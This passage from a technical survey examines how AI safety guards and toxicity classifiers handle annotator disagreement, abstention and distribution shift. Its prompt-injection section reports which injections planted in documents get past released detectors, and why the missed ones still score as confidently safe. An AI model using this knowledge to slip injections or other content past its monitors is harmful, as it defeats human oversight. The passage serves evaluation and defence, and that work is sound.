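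*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons annotators disagree. They may misunderstand the task, the policy may be unclear, or they may hold different values. In the 350 chatbot conversations studied, each rated by 123 people, some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's answer. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful claim, a case the policy didn't settle. Better instructions would help with both problems but would not make people with different values agree.

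### Confidence, disagreement and cost

Suppose 60% of potential labelers would call a prompt unsafe. If a dataset records the majority vote of 101 randomly chosen labelers, the label will be "unsafe" about 98% of the time. A guard model with an exact estimate of the split should therefore give this label a confidence of 0.98. The correct confidence falls to 0.68 if five people vote, and to 0.60 if one person labels the prompt. A user would be wrong to read 0.98 as near-unanimous agreement, because 40% of labelers would not call the prompt unsafe.

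The cost of acting is a separate matter. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, sets the cost of leaving a toxic comment up at 5, of removing a harmless one at 1, and of a review at 0.5. The share of people who call a comment toxic serves as the probability that it is toxic. Two comments then compare as follows:

| Share who call it toxic | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Cost of review | Cheapest action |
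|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.5 | Review |
| 60% | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Remove |

A model could be almost certain of the majority label for both comments. Under Chow's rule, these costs justify a review only when between 10% and 50% of people call the comment toxic. The first comment falls in that range and the second doesn't, even though people disagree much more about the second.

### Does low confidence find the disputed comments?

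Yadav tested this on 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a dataset that records the share of raters who called each comment toxic. Yadav included extra disputed comments in the sample and tested a commercial System One model, the type that Mazzoni and Failla tested on Reddit's rules.

Yadav compared two signals for choosing which comments to review. The first was low confidence, meaning a toxicity probability close to 0.5. The second was the average entropy of the model's answers to six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat, an insult or an attack on someone's identity. This average is high when several of the six probabilities are close to 0.5. The table shows how well each signal found the quarter of comments that raters disputed most, and the area under a risk-coverage curve that uses the costs above.

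| Order of review | AUROC for disputed comments | Cost-weighted AURC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence first | 0.457 | 0.504 |
| High entropy on six questions first | 0.750 | 0.542 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.546 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0.417 |

Yadav warns that reviewing only low-confidence posts can systematically keep satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language away from human reviewers. The model was slightly more confident on disputed comments than on others, but the correlation between its uncertainty and human disagreement was only −0.04, which is close to zero. An operator who reviewed the fifth of comments on which the model was least confident would find roughly a fifth of the disputed ones, about as many as by picking at random.

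When raters disagree about a comment, the model's confident prediction may match the majority or contradict it. The model gave "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" a toxicity probability of 0.96, and 59% of raters called it toxic. With a roughly 60-40 split like this, high confidence in the majority label can be justified. Another comment also got 0.96, but only 30% of raters called it toxic, so the model was confidently wrong. Overconfidence was common. When the model gave a probability of 0.97, on average only 49% of raters called the comment toxic.

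Low confidence was the better signal for reducing loss from errors, but it achieved only about a third of the improvement that perfect ordering would give over random ordering. It worked partly by coincidence, because the model's raw score of 0.5 corresponded after recalibration to 24% of raters, close to the one-in-six share at which leaving a comment up and removing it had equal expected loss. The comments with the lowest confidence were therefore also the ones where acting automatically led to the most loss. Ranking comments by how close their recalibrated probability was to one in six did equally well, and an operator can adapt that rule if it weights errors differently.

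These results don't show that a guard model's confidence is unrelated to disagreement about the label. Yadav ran five guard models on 435 of the comments, but reports only how well they detected toxicity. Their AUROC ranged from 0.57 for Llama Guard 3 to 0.83 for ShieldGemma 2B, perhaps because developers train guards to detect clear policy violations rather than rudeness. Google's Perspective and a version of Detoxify are specialised toxicity classifiers trained on Civil Comments. Their own confidence identified disputed comments with AUROCs of about 0.75 and 0.77, and the entropy signal did worse for both.

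Yadav lists several other limits. The share of raters doesn't show whether a case is subtle or some raters made a mistake, and it comes from one pool of raters. The audit covers one System One model, which may have seen this public dataset in training. The six questions mirror the dataset's categories. On a hate-speech dataset from another platform, the entropy signal's AUROC for disputed comments fell to 0.52.

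### Predicting how people would split

A guard can also learn to predict the shares directly. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, trains on the percentage of annotators who chose each category. Its evaluation counts a text as belonging to a category only if at least 60% of annotators chose it.

Retraining on the annotators' splits may add little, though. Bisharat and colleagues took a severity model trained on majority labels and used a version of the Brier score to measure how far its probabilities were from the annotators' split. Temperature scaling, fitted only to the majority labels, lowered the score from 0.294 to 0.182. A 12-parameter correction fitted to the annotators' splits lowered it to 0.144, and also training the model on the splits lowered it to 0.137. In simulations, the best achievable score was 0.069 rather than zero, because five annotators are only a sample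 of the people who might have labelled each comment.

The correction worked almost as well when the researchers fitted it with one label per comment instead of five. An operator could therefore add it to an existing model with only one label per comment, but would still need several per comment to measure the result. A closer match on average may not be enough for choosing which posts to review, because Bisharat and colleagues also found that model confidence did not track human disagreement.

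### Why abstention helps some groups less

Abstention usually lowers the average error rate, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, showed that it can widen accuracy gaps between groups. Their argument uses the margin. For a correct decision, the margin is the confidence, measured here as half the absolute logit difference. For a wrong decision, it is minus that number. A system with a cut-off $\tau$ acts correctly on margins of at least $\tau$, acts wrongly on margins of $-\tau$ or less, and abstains in between. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of a group's margins, the accuracy of the decisions acted on is

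$$A(\tau)=\frac{1-F(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)+F(-\tau)}$$

Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with different averages and a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.88.

| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Coverage at a cut-off of 1 | Accuracy at a cut-off of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 34% | 71% |
| −0.2 | 42% | 33% | 35% |

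Abstention removes most of the first group's errors, helps the second group less, and lowers accuracy for the third. Jones and colleagues prove that, for any symmetric distribution that is left-log-concave, raising the cut-off increases accuracy if accuracy starts at 50% or more and reduces it if accuracy starts lower. Left-log-concave means that the logarithm of $F$ is concave at all points up to the mean, which is true of the bell curve.

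A guard's accuracy on harmful prompts can easily be below 50% before any are sent to reviewers. Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, so its accuracy on them was about 39%. If its margins on these prompts are roughly bell-shaped, a higher cut-off would send more of the misses to reviewers, but the guard would miss a larger share of the harmful prompts it still decided by itself.

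Jones and colleagues tested five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, in which a model can learn a misleading association, such as between hair colour and gender. Each group combined a label with the attribute that misled the model. Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst group behaved differently:

- On CelebA, where the model identified celebrities' hair colour, it fell.
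- On MultiNLI, where the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model abstained on half the inputs. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.
- On Civil Comments, with groups based on toxicity and mentions of Christianity, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. A summary from the Stanford AI Lab adds that it never gained more than 10 points until coverage was so low that the estimates became noisy.

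The worst group has more errors to begin with, so Jones and colleagues also checked whether abstention treated the groups equally. For each classifier, they randomly drew the same numbers of correct and wrong decisions as it had acted on, ignoring the groups. The worst group would have done better under this random draw, so the classifiers were disproportionately confident in that group's errors.

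Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a training method that minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, worked better. With it, abstention improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on all five datasets. The method needs group labels for the training data, which many developers don't have.

### A later test on toxic comments

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, repeated the test with DistilBERT on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments. The classifier's error rate was 5.35% without abstention and 0.75% when it abstained on the 30% of comments with the lowest confidence.

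Comments that mention white people benefited much less from abstention. Their error rate was 19.9 points higher than that of comments mentioning no identity group before abstention, and 11.4 points higher after it. The gap narrowed, but the ratio of the two error rates grew from about 5 to at least 15. For comments that mention women, the gap fell from 3.6 points to 0.1. Many of the remaining errors were confident false alarms. For example, the classifier gave the harmless comment "His skin is white like the Clintons" a toxicity probability of 0.91.

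The overall ECE was 0.013, but it was 0.087 for comments mentioning white people and 0.144 for those mentioning Jewish people. These groups have only 276 and 83 comments, respectively, so part of the difference may be due to the small samples.

Group DRO failed in this test because it raised the overall ECE to 0.134, and the error rate among accepted decisions rose as the classifier abstained more. Surana had trouble balancing the groups during training because some were very small, and this may be why the results differ from those of Jones and colleagues. An operator who uses Group DRO should check the risk-coverage curves again after training.

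### The same post in another form

Groups can also differ in how they write. Many bilingual people mix languages in one sentence (code-mixing). In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) turned 3,017 English posts into Tamil-English versions with the same meaning and into Tamil-only versions. They trained a multilingual BERT classifier on English and used English data to set two thresholds for its hate scores. The system allowed posts that scored below the lower threshold, flagged those above the upper one and sent the rest to review.

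About 26.5% of the posts received a different action in code-mixed form than in English. For example, the system allowed the English version of a statement that Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group but flagged the code-mixed version. The table shows the error rates and two rules for sending more posts to review. The confidence rule sends every post with confidence below 0.965, and the disagreement rule sends every post whose English and code-mixed versions get different actions.

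| Input and rule | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged | Posts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, two thresholds | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Code-mixed, two thresholds | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Code-mixed, confidence rule | 1.6% | 3.2% | 41.7% |
| Code-mixed, disagreement rule | 0.3% | 4.6% | 35.5% |

The disagreement rule let through fewer hateful posts than the confidence rule and needed fewer reviews, but it wrongly flagged more harmless posts. It cannot catch an error that the system makes on both the English and code-mixed versions of a post. Of the hateful posts that the system allowed in English, it also allowed only 8.6% in code-mixed form, so the rule caught the rest. But the system repeated 66.7% of its wrongful flags on the code-mixed versions, and the rule left those in place.

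In use, the operator would have only the user's post and would need to translate or normalise it to get a second version. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues didn't test that step or measure the resources it needs. They generated their mixed posts automatically and removed about a quarter of the candidates, so the flip rate may differ for posts that bilingual people write.

A classifier can have a low flip rate without deciding any posts itself. HateBERT's flip rate was zero because it sent both forms of every post to review.

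### Reporting errors by group and agreement

Operators should report selective risk and coverage separately for each group and language. On Tamil-only posts, the two-threshold system wrongly flagged 6.0% of harmless posts, compared with 6.9% for English. But it sent 63.7% of the Tamil posts to review, so Tamil speakers would have to wait for a human reviewer far more often than English speakers. A separate certificate for each group would need many more labels, as the sample sizes in *Available Guardrails* show.

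Evaluators should also break down selective risk by how strongly annotators agreed. On prompts with a 60-40 split, a guard that always chose the majority view would differ from the majority vote of five random annotators 32% of the time, so a high error rate on such prompts is partly noise in the labels. A high error rate is much stronger evidence of a fault in the guard when all the annotators agree.

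*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of images and text, shows one way to form the agreement groups, by sorting examples into five levels according to how three AI judges voted. On separate data with known labels, the share of unsafe requests at the five levels was 2.7%, 21.1%, 55.8%, 84.7% and 96.5%. An operator could report selective risk at each level without paying several people to label every example. People would still need to check the levels, because *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) found that models sometimes disagree on cases that are obvious to humans.

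A guard's measured accuracy also depends on who rates the conversations. In Oesterling and colleagues' data, most demographic groups considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority had labelled safe. A test that pools all raters counts a guard as correct when it agrees with the overall majority on those conversations, even if a group disagrees. Operators who record raters' backgrounds can also compare the guard's decisions with each group's own majority. Predicting the share of raters who would choose each label doesn't remove this problem. On a dataset of ironic and sincere texts, Bisharat and colleagues found that this approach matched both men's and women's judgements better but left the gap between the two groups unchanged, because the model gives one prediction per text.

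## What happens to confident decisions when the inputs change?

An operator can measure a guard's errors for every group and language and still miss errors on kinds of text that the tests didn't include. The system would send such texts to review if the guard's confidence fell, but often it doesn't, partly because of how the guard's last step calculates confidence.

### Distance from the training data does not lower confidence

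Most classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the text into a list of numbers, its features $x$, and the last layer computes the logit difference

$$d = w\cdot x + b$$

The weights $w$ define a single direction in feature space, and $d$ depends only on how far the text lies along that direction. A text's features can change by any amount at right angles to $w$ without changing its score.

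Suppose a guard uses two features. The first, $x_1$, measures threatening wording, and the second, $x_2$, measures how much the text looks like a software tool's output. The benign training texts cluster around (−2, 0) and the harmful ones around (2, 0). Because $x_2$ hardly varied in training, it received no weight, and the guard computes $d = 1.5x_1$.

| Features of a new text | Distance to the nearest cluster | $d$ | Label and confidence |
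|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | 0 | −3 | Safe, 0.953 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | Unsafe, 0.818 |
| (−2, 30) | 30 | −3 | Safe, 0.953 |
| (−6, 30) | 30.3 | −9 | Safe, 0.9999 |

The text at (−2, 30) resembles nothing in the training data, yet it gets the same confidence as the most typical benign text. The text at (−6, 30) is slightly further away, and the classifier is nearly certain about it. The text with the lowest confidence in the table is close to the familiar harmful ones. A guard with 896 features would have 895 independent directions in which a text could move without changing its score.

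Confidence can also stay high when the earlier layers place an attack among the benign texts. For example, an email might contain a planted instruction to answer in another language. The instruction is a prompt injection because it overrides the user's request, but its wording is harmless. A guard that has learned to recognise threatening wording might give this email the features (−2, 0), which lie among the benign texts. Measuring distance would therefore miss the email, although it would detect the text at (−2, 30).

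### Prompt-injection detectors with a frozen threshold

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three released prompt-injection detectors on changed inputs: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. It set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of 399 benign prompts from a public dataset, then kept that threshold for every other test. Two of the tests used emails and tables with an instruction added at the end. The instruction inserted scams or misinformation in one test and changed the form of the answer in the other, for example by asking for a translation or an encoding.

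| Test set | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| Missed: direct injections (source dataset) | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Missed: harmful instructions in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Missed: hijacking instructions in documents | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Missed: jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Wrongly flagged: the same documents without injections | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
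| Wrongly flagged: benign prompts with suspicious words | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

The detectors' miss rates range from 0.01 to 0.97. Biswas counts five shifts, but one is the dataset used to set the thresholds and another contains no attacks, so the table has only three tests of missed attacks under shift. Even before any shift, the detectors missed more than half of the direct injections, although Prompt Guard 2 had done far better on Meta's private benchmark.

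All three detectors did well on jailbreaks, where Liu and colleagues had found general guard models poorly calibrated. Biswas attributes their success to jailbreaks being close to the data the detectors' developers had in mind. The effect of a shift therefore depends on how the new texts relate to what a particular guard has learned.

Many of the injections that detectors miss work against an LLM. Biswas gave the documents to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with no other protection, and 41% of the injections took control of its answer. ProtectAI-v2 missed 64% of these successful attacks, and the two versions of Prompt Guard missed 60% and 97%. The attacks that a detector missed succeeded about as often as those it caught.

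To describe how confident the misses are, Biswas defines severity as the average of $1-p$ over the set $M$ of missed attacks, where $p$ is the risk score:

$$S = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}(1-p_i)$$

Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every combination of detector and test set with at least ten misses. These high values are partly built into the measure. A missed attack must score below the threshold $t$, so severity $S$ can never be lower than $1-t$, which is 0.996 for the larger Prompt Guard. Biswas acknowledges this limit and adds that the missed attacks' average scores were between two and thirty times lower than the threshold.

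The average scores over all attacks provide a check that doesn't depend on such low thresholds. The larger Prompt Guard gave the harmful instructions in documents an average risk score of 0.093. If more than 18.6% of them had scored 0.5 or higher, the average would have exceeded 0.093. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector would therefore miss at least 81% of these attacks, and its average confidence that the missed attacks were safe would be at least 0.907. The hijacking instructions had an average score of only 0.003, so the detector would catch at most one of the 150. Its high confidence in its misses therefore doesn't depend on the low thresholds, although the published severity figures partly do.

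Biswas also showed that an automated attacker can turn some working injections into confident misses.

### How pooled ECE can approach zero

The larger Prompt Guard had an ECE of 0.062 across all documents, with and without harmful instructions, which would pass many calibration checks. On the attacks alone, its scores averaged 0.907 below the correct value of 1. Biswas proves that any detector can have a low overall ECE and large errors on attacks when attacks are rare.

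His version of ECE compares the average risk score in each bin with the share of attacks in it. Let $y_i$ be 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign input. With $N$ inputs in total, a bin $b$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{N}\left|\sum_{i\in b}(y_i-p_i)\right|$$

Suppose $m$ missed attacks each have a risk score of at most $e$. Each adds $1-p_i$, which is no more than 1, to the sum for its bin. By the triangle inequality, adding these $m$ attacks can raise the total over all bins by at most $m/N$. If $m$ stays fixed while more benign inputs arrive, $m/N$ tends to zero. Severity is the average of the same quantities $1-p_i$ over the missed attacks only. Each is at least $1-e$, so

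$$S \ge 1-e \qquad\text{while}\qquad \text{contribution to ECE} \le \frac{m}{N}$$

The bound covers only the part of the ECE that comes from misses. For the whole ECE to approach zero, the detector's scores on benign inputs must also be accurate, for example by nearly all being close to 0.

Prompt Guard's pooled ECE of 0.062 means little on this test set, where 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks. A program that gave every input a risk score of 0 would miss every attack, yet its ECE would be 60/838, or 0.072, which is barely worse. Prompt Guard still caught 78% of these attacks at its very low threshold, so its scores contained useful information that its ECE hardly reflected.

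Severity, the error on attacks alone, should not replace ECE, though, because it can be high even when calibration is perfect. Suppose 10 of 1,000 similar documents contain attacks that a detector cannot distinguish from the rest. A calibrated detector gives all 1,000 a risk score of 0.01, so ECE is zero but severity is 0.99. An operator who sees high severity should also check whether the detector ranks attacks above harmless documents, since it may be estimating the attack rate accurately without being able to tell which documents contain attacks.

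### Harmful wording and hidden instructions

Biswas tested what the detectors respond to by using instructions with either harmful or harmless wording, first alone and then inside a document. A detector that recognised planted instructions should give higher scores once the instruction appears in a document. These are the average risk scores:

| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
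|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to an injection's content rather than its structure. The evidence is clearest for the larger Prompt Guard, whose scores depend mostly on whether the wording is harmful. ProtectAI-v2 fits less well, because it scored harmless wording higher than harmful wording when the instruction stood alone. Its scores fell sharply when the instruction was placed inside a document, but the extra length wasn't the cause, since meaningless padding of the same length did not lower them.

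Fomin found a related problem in detectors trained on LLM activations. Between 28% and 44% of their most important interpretable features were shortcuts, which lost their value or reversed their meaning when Fomin left a particular dataset out of training. A detector's confidence can therefore rest on patterns that hold only in the datasets its developers used.

### When the features change but the text does not

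Some safety classifiers use features from an LLM, and updating that LLM can change the features of every text. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such updates in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained logistic regressions to detect toxic comments from the features of two Qwen models, using a balanced sample of 10,000 comments from Civil Comments. They then perturbed the features of 2,000 test comments and left the classifiers unchanged.

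AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90 before the disturbance but soon fell to about 0.5. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, which is close to guessing on balanced data, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Of the wrong decisions, 72% had confidence above 0.8, and decisions made with about 90% confidence were right only 56% of the time. The 72% figure doesn't quite match another published figure. Confident errors reportedly made up 38.4% of all test comments, which would be about 80% of the errors at 51.7% accuracy.

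Noise has this effect because it changes the sign of $d$ without reliably reducing its magnitude. Suppose a toxic comment has $d = 2$, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.88 in the correct label. If the noise adds −5, $d$ becomes −3, and the classifier chooses the wrong label with a confidence of 0.95.

Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning, which trains an LLM to follow requests, makes its features harder to use for safety. Toxic and harmless comments overlapped more in the instruction-tuned model's features than in the base model's (18.7% against 12.3%), and confident errors were more common (42.1% against 35.2%). But the instruction-tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the base model had 0.6 billion, so the differences could come from size. Separating the two causes would require comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model.

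### How realistic is the simulated drift?

Sahoo and colleagues describe the disturbance that caused the collapse as a turn of about 1°. Their formula gives a much larger one. It adds independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.02$ to each of 896 features, so the noise vector has a typical length of

$$0.02\times\sqrt{896}\approx 0.60$$

The original feature vector has length 1, and random noise in so many dimensions is nearly at right angles to it, so adding the noise turns the vector by about $\arctan(0.60)$, or 31°. At the largest setting, $\sigma = 0.15$, the noise is about 4.5 times as long as the original vector and leaves little of the comment's meaning.

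Another simulated update moved every comment's features by the same amount in the same direction. This adds the same number to every $d$, apart from a small effect from rescaling the vectors afterwards. Accuracy could collapse if all the comments moved to one side of the decision boundary, but their order by $d$ would hardly change, so AUROC should stay high. The study nevertheless reports AUROC near 0.5 for this kind of drift too, which does not follow from its formulas.

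Sahoo and colleagues say that the size of drift in real model updates is unknown, and that the noise they used may not resemble it. Their study shows that a linear classifier can remain confident after its features have stopped being useful, but not that a routine update would cause this. Guards such as Llama Guard compute features with their own weights, so an update to the chatbot they protect doesn't change those features. Operators of a classifier that uses another model's features should retest it, and probably retrain it, whenever that model changes.

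### Abstention on degraded satellite images

Evidence from image classification suggests that overconfidence under shift is not limited to text. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) attached linear classifiers to 16 fixed image models and tested them on four datasets, mostly of satellite and aerial photographs, adding simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

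| Condition | Accuracy | Excess AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84% | 0.038 |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 34% | 0.187 |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 15% | 0.201 |

Abstaining on the 10% of images with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on clean data, but this gain fell to zero as the changes to the images became more severe. For a few models, abstaining lowered accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that a system cannot use confidence to avoid errors it makes with high confidence.

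Part of the decline follows from lower accuracy alone. If a model is 84% accurate, abstaining on a tenth of the images with perfect ranking would raise accuracy to 93.3%, a gain of 9.3 points. At 15% accuracy, even perfect ranking would gain only 1.7 points. The rise in excess AURC is better evidence that the ranking got worse, because that measure compares each model with perfect ranking at the same accuracy.

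Cloud also hides an image's content, whereas most attacks on a guard leave the text readable. The study is evidence of a weakness in linear classifiers with fixed features, but the size of the effect doesn't carry over to guards.

One of its findings is relevant to detecting a shift. Models whose features moved least when the images deteriorated tended to become the most overconfident. Small movement can mean that a model is robust, or that its features don't capture the change. The correlation was moderate, and one model with stable features was also the least overconfident.

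### Which assumption each kind of shift breaks

The methods in the earlier sections depend on different conditions staying the same. The table separates three kinds of shift: unfamiliar inputs, a change in the share of traffic that is harmful, and a change in policy.

| Method | What must stay the same | Unfamiliar inputs | Different share of harm | Changed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The share of harmful inputs at each raw score | Can break it | Breaks it, but a known new share gives the correction | Breaks it |
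| Thresholds based on costs | The accuracy of the probabilities | Can break them | Breaks them, with the same correction | Breaks them |
| Reviewing the riskiest passes | The ranking of harmful above benign inputs | Can break it | Ranking holds | Can break it |
| Certificate for accepted decisions | The whole mix of inputs and labels | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Certificate for the share of harm missed | The mix of harmful inputs | Breaks it if the attacks change | Holds | Breaks it |
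| Influence diagnostics | Relevant training examples whose labels are still correct | Breaks them | Scores hold, but error rates at a cut-off change | Breaks them |
| Correctness model | The kinds of input on which the guard errs | Can break it | Ranking within each label holds, but probabilities break | Breaks it |

A change in the share of harmful inputs is the easiest to handle because it leaves much of the ranking of decisions intact. On the held-out datasets in *CorrectGuard*, correctness models were poorly calibrated but still ranked decisions usefully, which fits this pattern.

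Recalibration gives mixed results on unfamiliar inputs. For models pre-trained on satellite images, Lehmann and colleagues fitted a temperature on clean images, and ECE under moderate cloud barely changed, from 0.400 to 0.403. Replacing the linear layer with a Gaussian process, which averages over many possible classifiers, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

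Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, had better results with temperature scaling. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models to choose among listed options and give each a probability, as general decision models such as Jev do. A temperature fitted on familiar tasks lowered the average ECE on shifted ones from 0.126 to 0.087 for the smaller model and to 0.078 for the larger. The temperature may have helped because these models were too confident on the shifted tasks, even though the shift was milder than heavy cloud. Neither result shows that a temperature will transfer to a new attack.

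Saeed and colleagues also measured how often certified thresholds fail. They used Learn-then-Test to certify an error rate of at most 10%, then applied the thresholds to nine shifted test sets, with three training runs each. Some test sets introduced new tasks, such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. Others made changes such as reordering the options or including requests that fitted none of them. The table shows how many of the 27 tests had an actual error rate above 10%.

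| Rule for accepting a decision | Small model: failures | Small model: coverage | Larger model: failures | Larger model: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, certified threshold | 15 | 43.4% | 5 | 55.5% |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified threshold | 5 | 37.9% | 3 | 55.8% |
| Conformal sets with a single option | 14 | 53.6% | 9 | 73.8% |
| Score with consistency or format checks, stricter of two certified thresholds | 3 | 32.8% | 2 | 52.7% |

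The certificates were valid for the data used to produce them, but no statistical rule can guarantee an error rate on shifted data that the labels don't cover. On the banking messages and a set of financial news topics, the small model was wrong on 30% to 60% of its most confident 5% of decisions, so raising the threshold to accept only those decisions would not have met the target.

The researchers suggest that the learned score did better than confidence partly because it also used the number of options and the top option's lead over the runner-up. With only two labels, neither adds information beyond confidence, so a two-label guard may gain less from a learned score. Saeed and colleagues found the stricter threshold in an analysis after the main tests, and they say the finding needs confirmation.

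### Fresh labels

Fresh labels are often easiest to get for benign examples, because an operator can collect ordinary documents from a new source. The operator can then reset the threshold using those documents. Biswas tried this with the documents in his test, again allowing 1% false positives, and the encoder detectors still missed 68% to 100% of the injections. ProtectAI-v2 had been wrongly flagging 39.7% of benign documents, so its threshold had to rise almost to 1, and it then missed 99.3% of the hijacking instructions. Resetting the threshold corrected the false alarms but couldn't separate attacks from benign documents with similar scores.

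In other guards, the main problem can be the threshold. Biswas also used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a detector by asking it whether a text contained an injection and reading the probability of its answer. At its frozen threshold, it missed 80.5% of the hijacking instructions, but its AUROC was 0.909, compared with 0.424 for ProtectAI-v2. It wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the benign documents, which leaves room for a lower threshold. Before retraining, an operator should also label some harmful examples from the new source and check the AUROC. If it is high, a new threshold may be enough.

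Retraining takes more labels. For every new task, Saeed and colleagues used 300 labelled examples to update the model and another 260 to check the update and certify a new threshold. The smaller model ended with an average accuracy of 70.5%, higher than with simpler update methods. The larger model's accuracy was 0.4 to 1.4 points lower than with those methods, because the rule for accepting an update was too strict.

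After all the updates, with new thresholds for the original tasks, the larger model handled 85.7% of inputs with 4.7% errors. The smaller one handled 64.5% with 11.6% errors, above the 10% target. These figures come from one run. A certificate with 90% confidence can fail even without a shift in the inputs, and a model updated for new inputs needs another test on the old ones.

Of the remedies discussed here, only fresh labels work when the policy changes, and even they may not restore coverage. In the earlier tests by Priye and colleagues, fresh labels restored accuracy at about half coverage after a small change in the correct labels, but produced no certificate after a larger change.

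### Reweighting old labels

If the new traffic contains familiar types of text in different proportions, an operator can reuse old labels by giving each example the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{frequency of such texts in the new traffic}}{\text{frequency in the old data}}$$

Suppose tool outputs made up 3% of 1,000 labelled examples but now make up 30% of traffic. Each of the 30 tool outputs gets a weight of 10, and each of the other 970 examples gets about 0.72. The usual approximation for the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative is

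$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}=\frac{1000^2}{3505}\approx 285$$

Reweighting requires no new labels, but it gives only the statistical precision of 285 examples, so certified coverage may fall. If the old data had no tool outputs, reweighting could not make up for their absence.

A changed share of harm needs less information. In the example of 10,000 prompts, the guard confidently blocks 60% of harmful prompts and about 0.4% of benign ones. If it starts to block 6.4% of all traffic, the new share of harmful prompts is approximately

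$$\frac{0.064-0.004}{0.60-0.004}\approx 0.10$$

The operator can then multiply the odds of harm by 11 to account for the rise from 1% to 10%, without labelling any new prompts. This assumes the guard's error rates stay the same. If the extra attacks are a kind the guard always misses, the block rate won't rise and the estimate won't change.

Fomin tried to make a detector handle unfamiliar attacks by reweighting the training data, balancing the classes, removing the directions that identify datasets, and training the detector to ignore which dataset a text came from. None of these methods closed the gap between familiar and held-out datasets.

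Pham and colleagues used a calibration loss that helped a threshold keep its coverage on new formats, but this is a change to make before deployment, and it needs access to the guard's weights.

### Drift detection

Operators can monitor inputs for changes without labels, but this doesn't measure whether a detector is making more errors. Biswas trained a classifier to distinguish the original attacks from those in each shifted set. It separated them almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99 to 1.00), even for the jailbreaks that the detectors handled well. An alarm based on this measure could not have distinguished harmless shifts from disastrous ones.

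Distance from familiar inputs also did little to identify which individual decisions were wrong in the tests by Saeed and colleagues. Used alone, it had AUROCs for detecting errors of 0.54 and 0.50 for the two models, where 0.50 is chance. Adding distance to their main score increased the number of failed targets. Similarly, adding distance to confidence worsened the ranking of image classifications in *ShiftGuard*. Some unfamiliar tasks were easy, and the models made confident mistakes on some familiar-looking questions.

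Monitoring the predicted labels worked much better when the shift was a change in how common the different answers were. Saeed and colleagues compared how often each label occurred in windows of 50 decisions with its usual frequency. This test detected 95% to 99% of such changes, with false alarms in at most 5% of unchanged streams. Monitors based on confidence or on the texts' features did not detect them.

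Average confidence is also worth monitoring against its usual value. Sahoo and colleagues argue that it cannot reliably reveal a failure, because 0.73 still looks acceptable, but comparing it with the usual 0.85 would be more sensitive. Confidence in a two-label decision lies between 0.5 and 1, so its average over 100 independent comments has a standard error of at most 0.025, and a fall of 0.12 is nearly five times that. The operator would know that something had changed, but not which decisions were wrong. A new mix of easy and difficult comments could also cause the same fall.

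An alarm is most useful for deciding when to collect labels. The alarm itself requires no labels, but stopping automatic decisions after every alarm reduces coverage, and labels are still needed to find out whether the guard has become less accurate.

### Audited conformal prediction

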